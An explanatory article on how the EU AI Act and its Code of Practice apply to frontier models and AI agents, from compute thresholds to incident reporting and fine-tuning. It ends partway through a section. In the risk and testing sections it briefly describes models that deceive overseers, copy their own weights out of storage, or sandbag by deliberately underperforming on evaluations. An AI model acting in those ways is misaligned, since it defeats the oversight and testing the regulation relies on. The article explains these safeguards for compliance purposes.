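# The EU AI Act, frontier models and autonomous AI agents: what the law covers from training to retirement, and whether its risk tiers fit

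## What the AI Act regulates and how its risk tiers work

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its main duties take effect in stages until August 2028. It applies to anyone who puts AI on the EU market or uses it there professionally, including companies with no office in Europe. According to the European Commission's question-and-answer page *Scope and objectives*, the Act excludes AI designed exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, as well as research and development before release.

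The Act regulates AI systems and general-purpose AI models (GPAI models). An AI system is a working application, such as a chatbot or a program that sorts job applications. A GPAI model is the trained model inside many such applications and can do a wide range of distinct tasks. The Act sorts systems into risk tiers, mainly by the use their makers intend, and covers GPAI models in a separate chapter, with extra duties for the most capable. An AI agent is a system that plans, uses tools and carries out several steps towards a goal with little human involvement. Both sets of rules usually apply to agents, although the Act never names them.

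### A law on the pattern of product safety

EU product-safety laws cover goods such as toys, lifts and medical devices. Under them a manufacturer has to show that a product meets set requirements before selling it, and public authorities can later order a dangerous product off the market. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), a legal study of how the Act handles agents, traces the Act's pre-market checks to these laws. The Act's 68 definitions (European Commission, *Article 3*) also include product-safety terms such as CE marking, recall, withdrawal and "notified body", an organisation with official status to check products against the rules.

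The AI Act holds the provider chiefly responsible for an AI product. A provider is whoever develops an AI system or a GPAI model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name or trademark, even if it is free. A deployer is whoever uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional activity. Deployers have fewer duties than providers, and one company can be both.

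The duties begin when a provider places a system or model on the market. "Placing on the market" means first making it available in the EU by supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity. For systems, Article 3 has a second trigger, "putting into service", which covers supply to a deployer for first use and the provider's own use. A company that builds a system and runs it only in-house can therefore become a provider without selling anything. Article 3 contains no equivalent trigger for models.

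A system's tier depends on its intended purpose, which is the use the provider intends for it, including the context and conditions of use, as described in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The Commission calls this approach "in line with the existing EU product safety legislation". It suits a product with a clear purpose, such as a lift, but the provider of an agent that will attempt whatever a user types has more trouble naming a purpose. Gardhouse and colleagues think much depends on how authorities interpret the concept for such systems.

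### Four tiers for AI systems

Article 3 defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The legislators assessed most of this risk in advance and listed the practices and uses that fall under each tier. A provider finds its system's tier by checking these lists, rather than starting with its own risk estimate.

The top tier consists of prohibited practices. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine, including emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. For example, an employer may not use software that infers employees' feelings from their faces, except for medical or safety reasons, such as monitoring whether a pilot is tired. The ninth prohibition, on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, was added in 2026.

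High-risk systems are lawful but subject to the heaviest duties. A system can enter this tier in two ways. The first is through Annex I, which lists EU product laws. It covers a system that is a product under one of those laws, or a safety component of one, if a third party must assess the product. Some medical software qualifies, for example. The second is through Annex III, which lists sensitive uses in eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. A standard example is CV-sorting software for recruitment. Its provider must put it through a conformity assessment, which covers matters such as data quality and human oversight, before it reaches the market.

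The third tier consists of transparency duties under Article 50. An ordinary customer-service chatbot belongs here because people could mistake it for a human, so its provider must make sure they know they are dealing with an AI. Providers of systems that generate synthetic text, images, audio or video must also mark the output as artificial.

Everything else is in the lowest tier. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) give an e-mail spam filter as an example of an AI system, but it appears on none of the lists. Most AI systems are in this position and have almost no obligations under the Act. The Commission expects "the vast majority of systems" to face no requirements at all, which slightly overstates the case because Article 4 asks every provider and deployer to support the AI literacy of its staff.

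A system can fall into more than one tier and carry the duties of each, although the Commission draws the tiers as a pyramid, which can suggest that each system has only one place in it. For example, a chatbot that interviews job applicants and scores them is subject to both the high-risk requirements and the transparency duties.

### The separate rules for general-purpose models

The Commission proposed the Act on 21 April 2021. According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its negotiating position in December 2022 and reached a political deal with the European Parliament on 9 December 2023. Gardhouse and colleagues recount that the rules for GPAI models came late in this process. These rules addressed the difficulty of classifying such models by purpose, since a model that can draft contracts, write code and tutor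 children has no single purpose.

The duties in this part of the Act therefore depend on what a model can do. A GPAI model is one that shows "significant generality", competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into many applications. Its provider must document it, give information to the companies that build on it, respect copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models have fewer duties. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with large cyberattacks. The law presumes that a model poses such risks if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of computing.

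Recital 97, in the Act's explanatory preamble, distinguishes models from systems. Under this recital, models "do not constitute AI systems on their own" and need further components, such as a user interface, to become systems (*AI Act Documents*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). A lab that offers a model alone through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software use the model, has placed a model on the market. Once somebody adds a chat window, the result is a system. If that system can still serve many purposes, as the model can, it is a general-purpose AI system under the Act and remains subject to the risk tiers.

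Suppose a lab sells API access to its model, a software firm uses the model to build a customer-service agent, and a retailer buys the agent to deal with shoppers. The lab is the provider of a GPAI model. The software firm is the provider of an AI system, and the retailer is its deployer. A shopper who asks the agent for a refund is neither a provider nor a deployer, since shopping is a personal activity.

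If the lab sold the agent itself, it would hold both provider roles, and the agent would have a different supervisor. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises GPAI models, has exclusive authority over a system when the same corporate group made both the system and its model. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, extended that authority from single companies to groups, with exceptions for some sectors that have their own regulators. A national authority would ordinarily supervise the software firm's agent.

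### Why an agent is an AI system

There is no settled definition of an agent. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, a guide to compliance for companies that build agents, list five functional marks:

- it breaks a goal into sub-tasks and decides their order;
- it calls on external tools such as databases and web browsers;
- it carries out intermediate steps without needing approval for each;
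- it changes things outside itself, for instance by sending e-mails or making payments;
- it adjusts its plan in the light of results.

Their customer-service example reads a customer's message, looks up the order history, writes a reply and processes the refund.

Nannini and colleagues argue that such an agent satisfies every element of the definition of an AI system in Article 3(1). The Commission's guidelines divide that definition into seven elements, so an agent can be checked against it fairly exactly. However, the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority.

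Any software meets the first element, a "machine-based system". The second, a design for "varying levels of autonomy", is also easy to meet, although the wording seems aimed at agents. The European Commission considers a program independent enough if it takes input from a person and produces an output that nobody exactly specified. The refund agent and the spam filter both easily meet this requirement.

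Autonomy thus brings a system within the Act but does not determine its risk tier. An agent that pays refunds unsupervised is in the same tier as one that asks a clerk to confirm each payment, if their intended purpose is the same. Under the guidelines, autonomy matters later, when a provider designs human oversight and other safeguards. For models, however, the Commission can consider autonomy and tool use when deciding whether to designate them as carrying systemic risk.

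The third element is that a system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Nannini and colleagues point to agents that accumulate memories or adjust to feedback. Whether these count as "self-learning" in the Commission's sense matters little, because the word "may" makes the element optional. An agent whose behaviour never changes after deployment can still meet the Act's definition of an AI system.

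Fourth, the system must work towards "explicit or implicit objectives". The refund agent's goal is to resolve a complaint, and it sets smaller goals along the way. The Commission distinguishes objectives, which are internal to the system, from the intended purpose, which is external and concerns the context of use. A company's virtual assistant might have the objective of answering questions accurately and the intended purpose of helping one department with certain tasks. For most software, the two remain closely aligned. An agent can take on new objectives with every instruction, but its legal classification still depends on the purpose its provider gave it.

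The fifth element, inference, excludes the most software. It requires the system to infer from its input how to generate outputs, using techniques such as machine learning or reasoning from encoded knowledge. Software that only executes rules written by people does not qualify. Some products sold as "agents" may be software of this kind, and calling them agents would not bring them under the Act. An agent that runs on a large language model meets this requirement, because the model learned from data how to produce its outputs.

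The sixth element is the system's outputs: "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". The list doesn't mention actions, but the words "such as" before it leave it open, and the Commission's reading of "decisions" covers most of what agents do. A recommendation that takes effect automatically becomes a decision. For example, an agent makes a recommendation when it suggests a refund to a clerk, and a decision when it sends the money itself.

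Finally, the outputs must be able to influence "physical or virtual environments", and the guidelines count data flows and other software as virtual environments. A refund changes a bank balance and a sales record, so the agent meets this condition. Every AI system has to meet it, including chatbots, so the definition covers agents without distinguishing them from other AI systems. Nannini and colleagues see this clause as exactly what separates agents from models that only produce text, which is a fair description of agents but not a legal distinction.

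### The Commission's position on agents

The European Commission reaches the same result in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, a short official answer. It states that agents are "not a separate category of AI under the AI Act" and that the existing definitions of an AI system and a GPAI model are "sufficient" to cover them. An agent will typically contain at least a GPAI model, and it will usually have some form of interface, which makes it a system. But people use the word "agent" for many different things, and an agent built on a narrow model would fall under the system rules alone.

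The Commission then goes through the most important rules, starting with the prohibitions on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities. It adds that complying with these may require safeguards in an agent's design. Article 50 applies if the agent is intended to interact with people or generate content, and the high-risk requirements apply if it meets the criteria for that tier. Providers of systemic-risk models must consider autonomous capabilities and agentic use when they manage risk.

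This account of what the Act covers is convincing, but it does not settle whether duties written for more predictable products work well for agents. The Commission calls its regulatory thinking on agents "only preliminary". Nannini and colleagues quoted that phrase in April 2026 and noted that the AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents. The phrase still appeared in the Commission's answer alongside the new high-risk dates from the Omnibus. However, the Commission has begun to gather evidence through a recent call for tenders on AI safety, which includes a contract for evaluating the safety and security of agents.

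### When the duties apply

The original Act was to apply generally from 2 August 2026, with some parts applying earlier and some later. The Digital Omnibus then postponed the high-risk duties. The Parliament voted for it on 16 June 2026, the Council adopted it on 29 June, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before those duties would have begun for Annex III systems. The amended timetable is as follows.

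| Date | What takes effect |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy and the first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of GPAI model providers |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of the GPAI duties; transparency duties under Article 50 |
| 2 December 2026 | Ninth prohibition; marking of synthetic content by generative systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 |
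| 2 August 2027 | GPAI duties for models already on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for Annex I products (originally 2 August 2027) |

The EU delayed the rules because preparations were behind schedule. Companies were to show compliance largely by following technical standards, but Europe's standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, missed their August 2025 deadline for writing them. Many member states were also late in setting up the authorities that would supervise the rules. The recitals of the regulation that introduced the delay cite both problems and conclude that keeping the original date would have raised costs without justification.

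The postponement also widens an exemption for older systems. A system already on the market when the high-risk duties start to apply will have to meet them only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If a single unit is lawfully on the market by then, later units of the same type and model are also exempt, as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

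The law therefore applies unevenly to agents. In December 2026, the provider of an agent that ranks job applicants must already comply with the prohibitions and transparency duties, and the AI Office can enforce the rules on the underlying GPAI model. The high-risk duties, which legislators wrote with uses like recruitment in mind, will not apply for another year.

No later amendment has moved these dates. In *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* of 24 November, Uuk (2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, and that civil-society groups were urging EU leaders to support full enforcement of the Act.

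## One frontier model followed from training to retirement

Suppose an AI lab plans to train a language model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, and to release it in the EU in September 2027. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the short pieces of text the model learns from. The rules described here are those in force in December 2026.

### Estimating the compute

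The lab first needs an estimate of its training compute, because the strictest duties for GPAI models usually depend on it. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token: two to run the model on the token, and four to work out how each parameter should change. This gives:

6 × 400 billion × 15 trillion = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

This is above the 10^25 FLOP threshold, so the law will presume that the lab's model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and therefore that it carries systemic risk.

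The lab can check the figure against its hardware. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a formula that multiplies the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they reach. With 16,000 chips that peak at 10^15 operations per second and run at 40 per cent of that, training would take about 65 days and pass the threshold after 18. The guidelines allow an error of 30 per cent either way, but an estimate 30 per cent lower would still be 2.5 × 10^25, so the lab can't use the margin to avoid the presumption.

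As a general rule, the lab must count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including pre-training, the long first run that builds its general abilities, and later fine-tuning. If the lab generates 100 private training examples with an AI model and keeps the best ten, it counts the compute for all 100. It can leave out safety testing and experiments that only informed its researchers. In distillation, a smaller model learns to imitate a larger "parent" model, and the lab can leave out the compute used to train the parent. A distilled model can therefore have much of its parent's ability while its own count stays below 10^25.

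### Notifying the Commission

The lab must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page. Labs reserve chips and plan their training long in advance, so under the guidelines, they should estimate their training compute before pre-training starts. If this lab approves its plan on 4 January 2027, it must notify the Commission by 18 January, even if training only begins in February. The notification gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains the method. A lab whose estimate is below 10^25 must keep monitoring its compute in case the total later exceeds the threshold.

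With its notification, the lab may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The lab bears the burden of proof and should supply benchmark results or forecasts of them. Safeguards don't count as an argument, because the European Commission regards them as a way to manage systemic risks that the model still poses. The lab's duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the case.

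This route could become more useful as models improve, because the Commission does not treat "high-impact capabilities" as a fixed level. A lab that trained a model with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP might have a reasonable case in 2027 if competitors were using far more compute and getting much better results. If the Commission accepted the argument, the extra duties would end, but the lab would have to notify the Commission again if the facts changed substantially. This lab expects its model to match the best, so it accepts the classification.

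### The threshold and designation

The threshold is still 10^25 in the text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, consolidated as of 27 July 2026. The Commission can amend the figure through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, without reopening the whole Act. Its overview page, *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, describes the threshold as "currently under review".

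There are good reasons for a review. The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. In a statement reproduced with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass 10^25 FLOP within a few years. They suggested updating the threshold, adding measures of capability, and giving providers a quick way to contest the presumption. Raising the threshold alone would not address distilled models, which is a reason to measure capability too.

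The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. It must first find, based on the criteria in Annex XIII, that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Prighter's *Annex XIII* reproduces these criteria, which include the model's reach in the EU market, its ability to learn new tasks, its "level of autonomy and scalability", and the tools it can access. The Commission says autonomy or tool use can be decisive. For example, it could designate a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP if that model matched the largest models at running long cyber operations by itself.

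A provider designated on these criteria takes on the extra duties when the Commission informs it of the decision. It can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The Commission can also designate a model whose provider failed to notify it as required, and the duties then apply from when the model met the condition. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets.

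### Duties that begin with training

The European Commission considers a model's life to start with the large pre-training run, not the small experimental runs before it, and to continue through development, availability on the market and use. Systemic-risk duties therefore apply from the first day of training. Everything the lab later does to the model is part of the same life, but different rules apply when another company modifies it. The Commission's reading fits awkwardly with the Act's definition of a provider as someone who places a model on the market, which matters if a model causes harm before release.

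The lab also has the basic duties of every GPAI provider, which the European Commission's *Article 53* page describes. Its technical documentation must include the model's evaluation results, and the AI Office can ask to see it. Its copyright policy must respect website owners' and publishers' opt-outs from text and data mining, and its summary of the training content must follow the AI Office's template.

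The duty to inform companies that build on the model is especially important for agents. A software firm building a refund agent, for instance, needs to know how reliably the model follows instructions when a customer tries to trick it. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen the gaps in knowledge between model providers, system providers and deployers. Documentation can narrow these gaps, but the lab writes it without knowing every tool that a customer will connect. Releasing the model as open source would not remove the documentation duties, because the open-source exemption excludes systemic-risk models.

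The Future of Life Institute's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* lists four duties that Article 55 adds for systemic-risk models. The lab must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it fail or misbehave. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including those from development, release and use. It must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. It must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

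Article 55 does not specify which dangers to test for or how much risk is too much. Most of the practical detail is in the Code of Practice.

### Who has signed the Code

The Code is voluntary and has three chapters. The Transparency and Copyright chapters are for all GPAI providers, and the Safety and Security chapter is for providers of systemic-risk models. The Commission and the member states have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance.

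The Commission's list of signatories to the Code, as quoted by AI for Less Suffering, includes Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Anthropic announced in July 2025 that it would sign. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, citing legal uncertainties and measures that it thought went beyond the Act. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, most relevant providers have signed the Code and are implementing it.

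Refusing to sign the Code doesn't remove any legal duties. A company in Meta's position must still show "alternative adequate means" of compliance and report its measures to the AI Office. The European Commission suggests that such a company compare its measures with the Code's in a gap analysis, and warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. The Commission will focus on whether signatories follow the Code, and may count their commitments in their favour when setting fines. But even full adherence to the Code doesn't create a legal presumption that a provider complies with the Act, which only harmonised European standards can do.

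### The framework and the four risks

The hypothetical lab signs the Code of Practice, and its first major task is to write a Safety and Security Framework, which explains how it will assess risks, decide whether they are acceptable, and respond to them. It must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. If it notifies on 18 January 2027, the four-week deadline is 15 February. It must send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval.

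The framework also has to set "trigger points" for lighter tests during the model's life. For example, the lab could run automated tests each time training has used another 10^25 FLOP, which would give it three checks before pre-training ends. If a check shows unexpected abilities, the lab has to look more closely. It must carry out a full assessment before release, whatever the checks show.

The Safety and Security chapter specifies four risks that every full assessment must cover:

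- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks.** The model could make it much easier to develop or use such weapons, or make an attack more damaging.
- **Loss of control.** People could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model, for example because it deceives them or copies itself.
- **Cyber offence.** The model could enable large, sophisticated cyberattacks, for instance by finding software vulnerabilities automatically.
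- **Harmful manipulation.** The model could help somebody to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

The lab must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Code's examples include major accidents and the concentration of power. For each risk it identifies, the lab describes scenarios in which the harm could happen, then estimates how likely and severe it would be. It may express the result as a number or a rating such as "moderate".

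### Testing what the model can do with tools

A model's test results depend heavily on the test conditions. If a tester asks it in a chat window to break into a computer network, it may only describe general methods. The same model might succeed if it is given a command line, 50 attempts, and scaffolding, which is a program that keeps it working through many steps. A lab that ran only the first test would underestimate the risk.

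Appendix 3.2 of the Code requires state-of-the-art "elicitation", meaning drawing out the full range of a model's abilities. The lab has to match the skill of people who might misuse the model, and test it with the tools and scaffolding it is likely to have in normal use. The lab must also reduce the chance of sandbagging, where a model recognises a test and deliberately performs badly. The evaluation team should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards, so that refusals don't hide dangerous abilities. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

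The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the practices of eight developers, including Meta and three Chinese companies, with this appendix. It records practices such as flexible limits on how much text a model can process in cyber tests, and CBRN results that count a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. The second method better represents a determined attacker, who can try again after failing.

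Independent outside evaluators must normally test the model as well. The lab may skip this step if the model is no riskier than one it has already assessed, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. The Code's example of such a search is a public call open for 20 business days. Labs could often use the second exception. Christoph (2026), in *The EU’s Real AI Leverage*, describes the supply of qualified evaluators as thin and finds no agreed standards for making their results comparable. A lab that goes ahead without outside evaluators must allow for the added uncertainty.

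### What the Code requires for agents

Much of the Safety and Security chapter is relevant to agents, but the European Commission highlights the provisions in this table.

| Provision | What it covers | What the lab must do |
|---|---|---|
| Appendix 1.3.1, points 5 and 7 | The model's ability to operate autonomously and plan over long periods | Consider these abilities as possible sources of systemic risk |
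| Appendix 1.3.3, points 1, 4 and 12 | Access to tools, the level of human oversight, and interactions with other AI | Consider these circumstances as possible sources of systemic risk |
| Appendix 3.2, second paragraph | The conditions for testing | Test with tools and scaffolding equivalent to those in expected use |
| Measure 5.1, point 7 | Safeguards for many agents operating together, such as ways to identify models, special communication protocols and incident monitoring | Choose appropriate safeguards, of which these are examples |

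Appendix 3.2 is the most demanding of these. If the lab plans to sell a coding agent that can run commands and install software, it must test the model with similar access. It must also consider what it knows about how other companies use similar models. But the lab cannot test the model in every product its customers might build. If a customer later connects the model to a bank's payment system, the earlier tests may reveal little about what happens there.

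The two lists of risk sources are weaker. They require the lab to consider autonomy and tools when it identifies risks, but they don't limit how autonomous the model may be. Measure 5.1 is weaker still for agents. The lab must have adequate safeguards, but it could choose others from the Code's list, such as filtering the model's outputs or limiting access to vetted users. A lab could therefore follow the Code fully and release a model for agents without any way to identify those agents online.

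These limits arise partly because the chapter covers models and leaves AI systems to the rest of the Act. The lab must still consider the software around the model and the computing power available to the model when it is used. If the lab runs its own agent, it must also monitor how the model behaves inside that agent.

### Deciding whether to release

After testing, the lab decides whether the risks are acceptable. For each of the four specified risks, it must define measurable capability tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. It then adds a safety margin for testing errors, later capability gains and safeguards that might fail.

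Suppose the lab's framework sets a cyber tier at a 50 per cent success rate in simulated attacks on company networks. The model succeeds in 38 per cent of them, but the lab's evaluators think better tools could add up to 15 percentage points, for a total of 53 per cent. The lab then has to treat the model as having reached the tier and put in place the safeguards its framework prescribes for it. It may release the model only if it finds the remaining risk acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict or delay the release, and assess the model again.

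The weak point is that the lab chose the 50 per cent figure itself. A competitor with the same model and the same test results could set its tier at 70 per cent and release without the extra safeguards. The Code requires both labs to justify their choices but does not specify which is right. Gardhouse and colleagues criticise this reliance on self-regulation and argue that providers' wide discretion could weaken the constraints on agents.

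There is a case for leaving the first choice to providers, because they know their models best and a number fixed in law could soon be out of date, as the compute threshold may already be. The AI Office also sees the unredacted framework, can compare it with those of other labs, and since August 2026 has been able to require further mitigation. But the criticism still seems partly right to me, because competing labs have a commercial reason to set generous limits and neither the Act nor the Code sets a minimum level of safety for all of them. The AI Office would need to develop one through its decisions or guidance.

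### Reporting to the AI Office

The lab explains its decision in a Safety and Security Model Report, which it must normally give the AI Office by the release date. If the lab is acting in good faith and sends an interim version without delay, it can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late. For a release on 1 September 2027, the final deadline would be 22 September.

The report describes the model and how the lab intends it to behave, and includes the system prompt, which is the instructions the model receives before a user writes anything. It gives the results of all relevant evaluations, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each, and compares the risks with and without safeguards. Perhaps most usefully, the lab must state the conditions under which its reasons for release would no longer hold. For example, if it relied on the model failing at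 long cyber operations, it would need to reassess if the model later succeeded at one.

The public sees much less. The lab has to publish summaries of its framework and model report only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it can remove sensitive commercial information from them.

Providers began to put these rules into practice in 2026. Christoph expected labs to prepare the first model reports that spring, and warned that regulators would struggle to compare them without a common format. On 31 July, two days before enforcement began, Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI had outlined how its safety, security and transparency work fits the Code. Such an account shows how a company interprets its commitments, but it is self-reported. The AI Office has also held technical discussions with providers about their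 risk management. The European Commission calls these discussions its "first tool of choice" for assessing compliance.

A smaller lab could start from the *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It is written from the perspective of a hypothetical developer, draws mainly on the Code, and has sections on monitoring, model reports and responsibility within the company. For company responsibility, the European Commission's October report, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), includes a detailed checklist for assigning four roles: overseeing risk management, managing the risks, supporting and monitoring that work, and giving assurance that it is adequate. Under the Code, the executive who monitors risk should not also run research or product development.

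### From release to retirement

After release, the lab monitors the model through sources such as user feedback, bug bounties and reports of misuse. It must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version and, in most cases, to the version with the fewest safeguards. The lab may not retaliate against evaluators for publishing their findings if they follow certain rules.

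If the model remains among the lab's most capable, the lab must send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months, with a few exceptions. It may have to send an update sooner if the model gets new tools, uses more computing power when it runs, or a serious incident occurs. When the lab itself makes a material change, it must finish the new assessment before releasing that change.

The Safety and Security chapter sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, counted from when the lab learns that its model was involved:

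- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights out of secure storage;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for breaches of fundamental-rights law.

The lab can send an initial report with incomplete information and add the rest later. It must include what it knows about the chain of events, which could be hard to reconstruct for an agent that took hundreds of steps inside a customer's software.

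The lab has security duties throughout the model's life. At a minimum, it must protect the model's weights (its learned parameters) against attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and a budget of up to €1 million. It must also guard against insiders, including AI models themselves. One of the Code's measures is to run models in sandboxes, isolated environments that make it harder for them to copy themselves elsewhere.

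If the lab withdraws the model from the market in 2030, the Code's post-market monitoring ends then, but its security commitment continues until the lab securely deletes the weights or makes them public. A retired model in storage could still be stolen and used. The lab must also keep its documentation for at least ten years after release, in this case until September 2037, and its incident records for at least five years.

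## A released model that is updated or fine-tuned

Labs usually change a model after releasing it. In March 2028, six months after release, the lab in the previous section might train its model further to improve it at long tasks. A software firm might then fine-tune the model for its own customers. The Act says little about either change. Recital 97 mentions that companies may modify or fine-tune a model into a new one, but no article states when a changed model counts as new.

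The rules used in practice are in the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on GPAI models. They are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, a legal overview that covers the Digital Omnibus, still lists them and mentions no replacement.

### The lab's own updates

The guidelines treat everything that the lab builds from the same large pre-training run as one model, both before and after release. The Commission chose this broad reading because some techniques make it hard to tell one model from the next, such as distillation, merging the weights of several models, and quantisation, which stores parameters less precisely to save memory. If the lab trains its model further and sells the result under a new name, such as "version 2", it is still the same model in law. A new large pre-training run starts a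 new model, with its own compute estimate.

Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a provider's own changes could create a new model, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final texts. In the final version, the compute test for modifications applies only to other companies.

The lab's March update therefore does not create a new model, however much compute it uses. The lab has to update its documentation and apply its copyright policy to any new training data. Later training also counts towards the 10^25 FLOP threshold. If a lab trained a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and later used another 2 × 10^24 to improve it, the total would be 1.1 × 10^25, and the lab would have to notify the Commission.

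For systemic-risk models, the more important question is whether an update requires a new risk assessment. Under the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a lab must redo the assessment and update its model report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its original reasons for releasing the model. The chapter's examples include further post-training, access to more tools and more computing power at run time, so an update can require a new assessment without changing any of the model's parameters.

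The March update is meant to make the model better at long tasks, which could matter for cyberattacks, so the lab should complete a full assessment before releasing it. It can reuse parts of the old assessment that are still appropriate. The lab then adds a log of the changes to its report and gives the AI Office access to the updated report within five business days. A quantised version that was cheaper to run and no more capable would probably not need any of this.

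The word "materially" leaves room for gradual change. In the previous section, the model succeeded in 38 per cent of simulated cyberattacks, and the lab had set its risk tier at 50 per cent. If the lab updated the model once a month and each update added two percentage points, the model would reach the tier in six months, though the lab might consider each update immaterial. If the lab has to send a report every six months, that report should show the trend.

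The broad reading also helps providers of older models. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance. The guidelines apply this grace period to a model's whole life, so a lab could keep improving the model without losing the extra time. Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) treats the effect of later changes as not fully settled.

### The one-third rule for other companies

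When another company modifies the model, it becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change is significant. The European Commission looks for a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicator for this is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For the lab's model, the line is:

3.6 × 10^25 ÷ 3 = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

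Suppose the software firm fine-tunes all 400 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of manuals and customer records. By the rule of thumb from the previous section, this takes:

6 × 400 billion × 100 billion = 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP

That is 0.7 per cent of the original compute and one-fiftieth of the threshold. The firm would need to train on 5 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, a third of what the lab used to build the model.

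The Commission chose a relative threshold because training on the same data takes more compute for a larger model. Under a fixed threshold, a company modifying a large model would become a provider after training on less data than a company modifying a small one.

Labs don't always disclose their training compute. If the modifier can't be expected to know the figure and can't estimate it, the guidelines use a fixed threshold instead. This is a third of 10^25 FLOP for systemic-risk models and a third of 10^23 FLOP for other GPAI models. The Commission generally considers a language model to be general-purpose if its training compute is above 10^23 FLOP. The table compares the lab's model with a smaller one that has 70 billion parameters, also trained on 15 trillion tokens.

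| Original model | Original compute | Line for the modifier | Fine-tuning needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 billion parameters, systemic risk | Known: 3.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 5 trillion tokens |
| 400 billion parameters, systemic risk | Unknown | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.4 trillion tokens |
| 70 billion parameters, no systemic risk | Known: 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.1 × 10^24 | 5 trillion tokens |
| 70 billion parameters, no systemic risk | Unknown | 3.3 × 10^22 | 80 billion tokens |

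The fallback is much stricter for the smaller model. A firm that fine-tuned it on 100 billion tokens would become a provider if it could not estimate the original compute, but would be far below the threshold if it could. Firms that modify ordinary models therefore have a good reason to ask for the original compute figure.

The fallback for systemic-risk models would also change if the Commission changed the 10^25 threshold. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that EU governments and experts had urged such a change, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*.

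It can be unclear who has modified a model. Many labs let customers upload training examples and then run the fine-tuning on their own servers. The guidelines call for assessing these arrangements case by case and suggest that control over the weights may be an important factor. If the lab keeps the weights, the change may count as the lab's own update, in which case the one-third rule would not apply.

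### What a modifier takes on above the line

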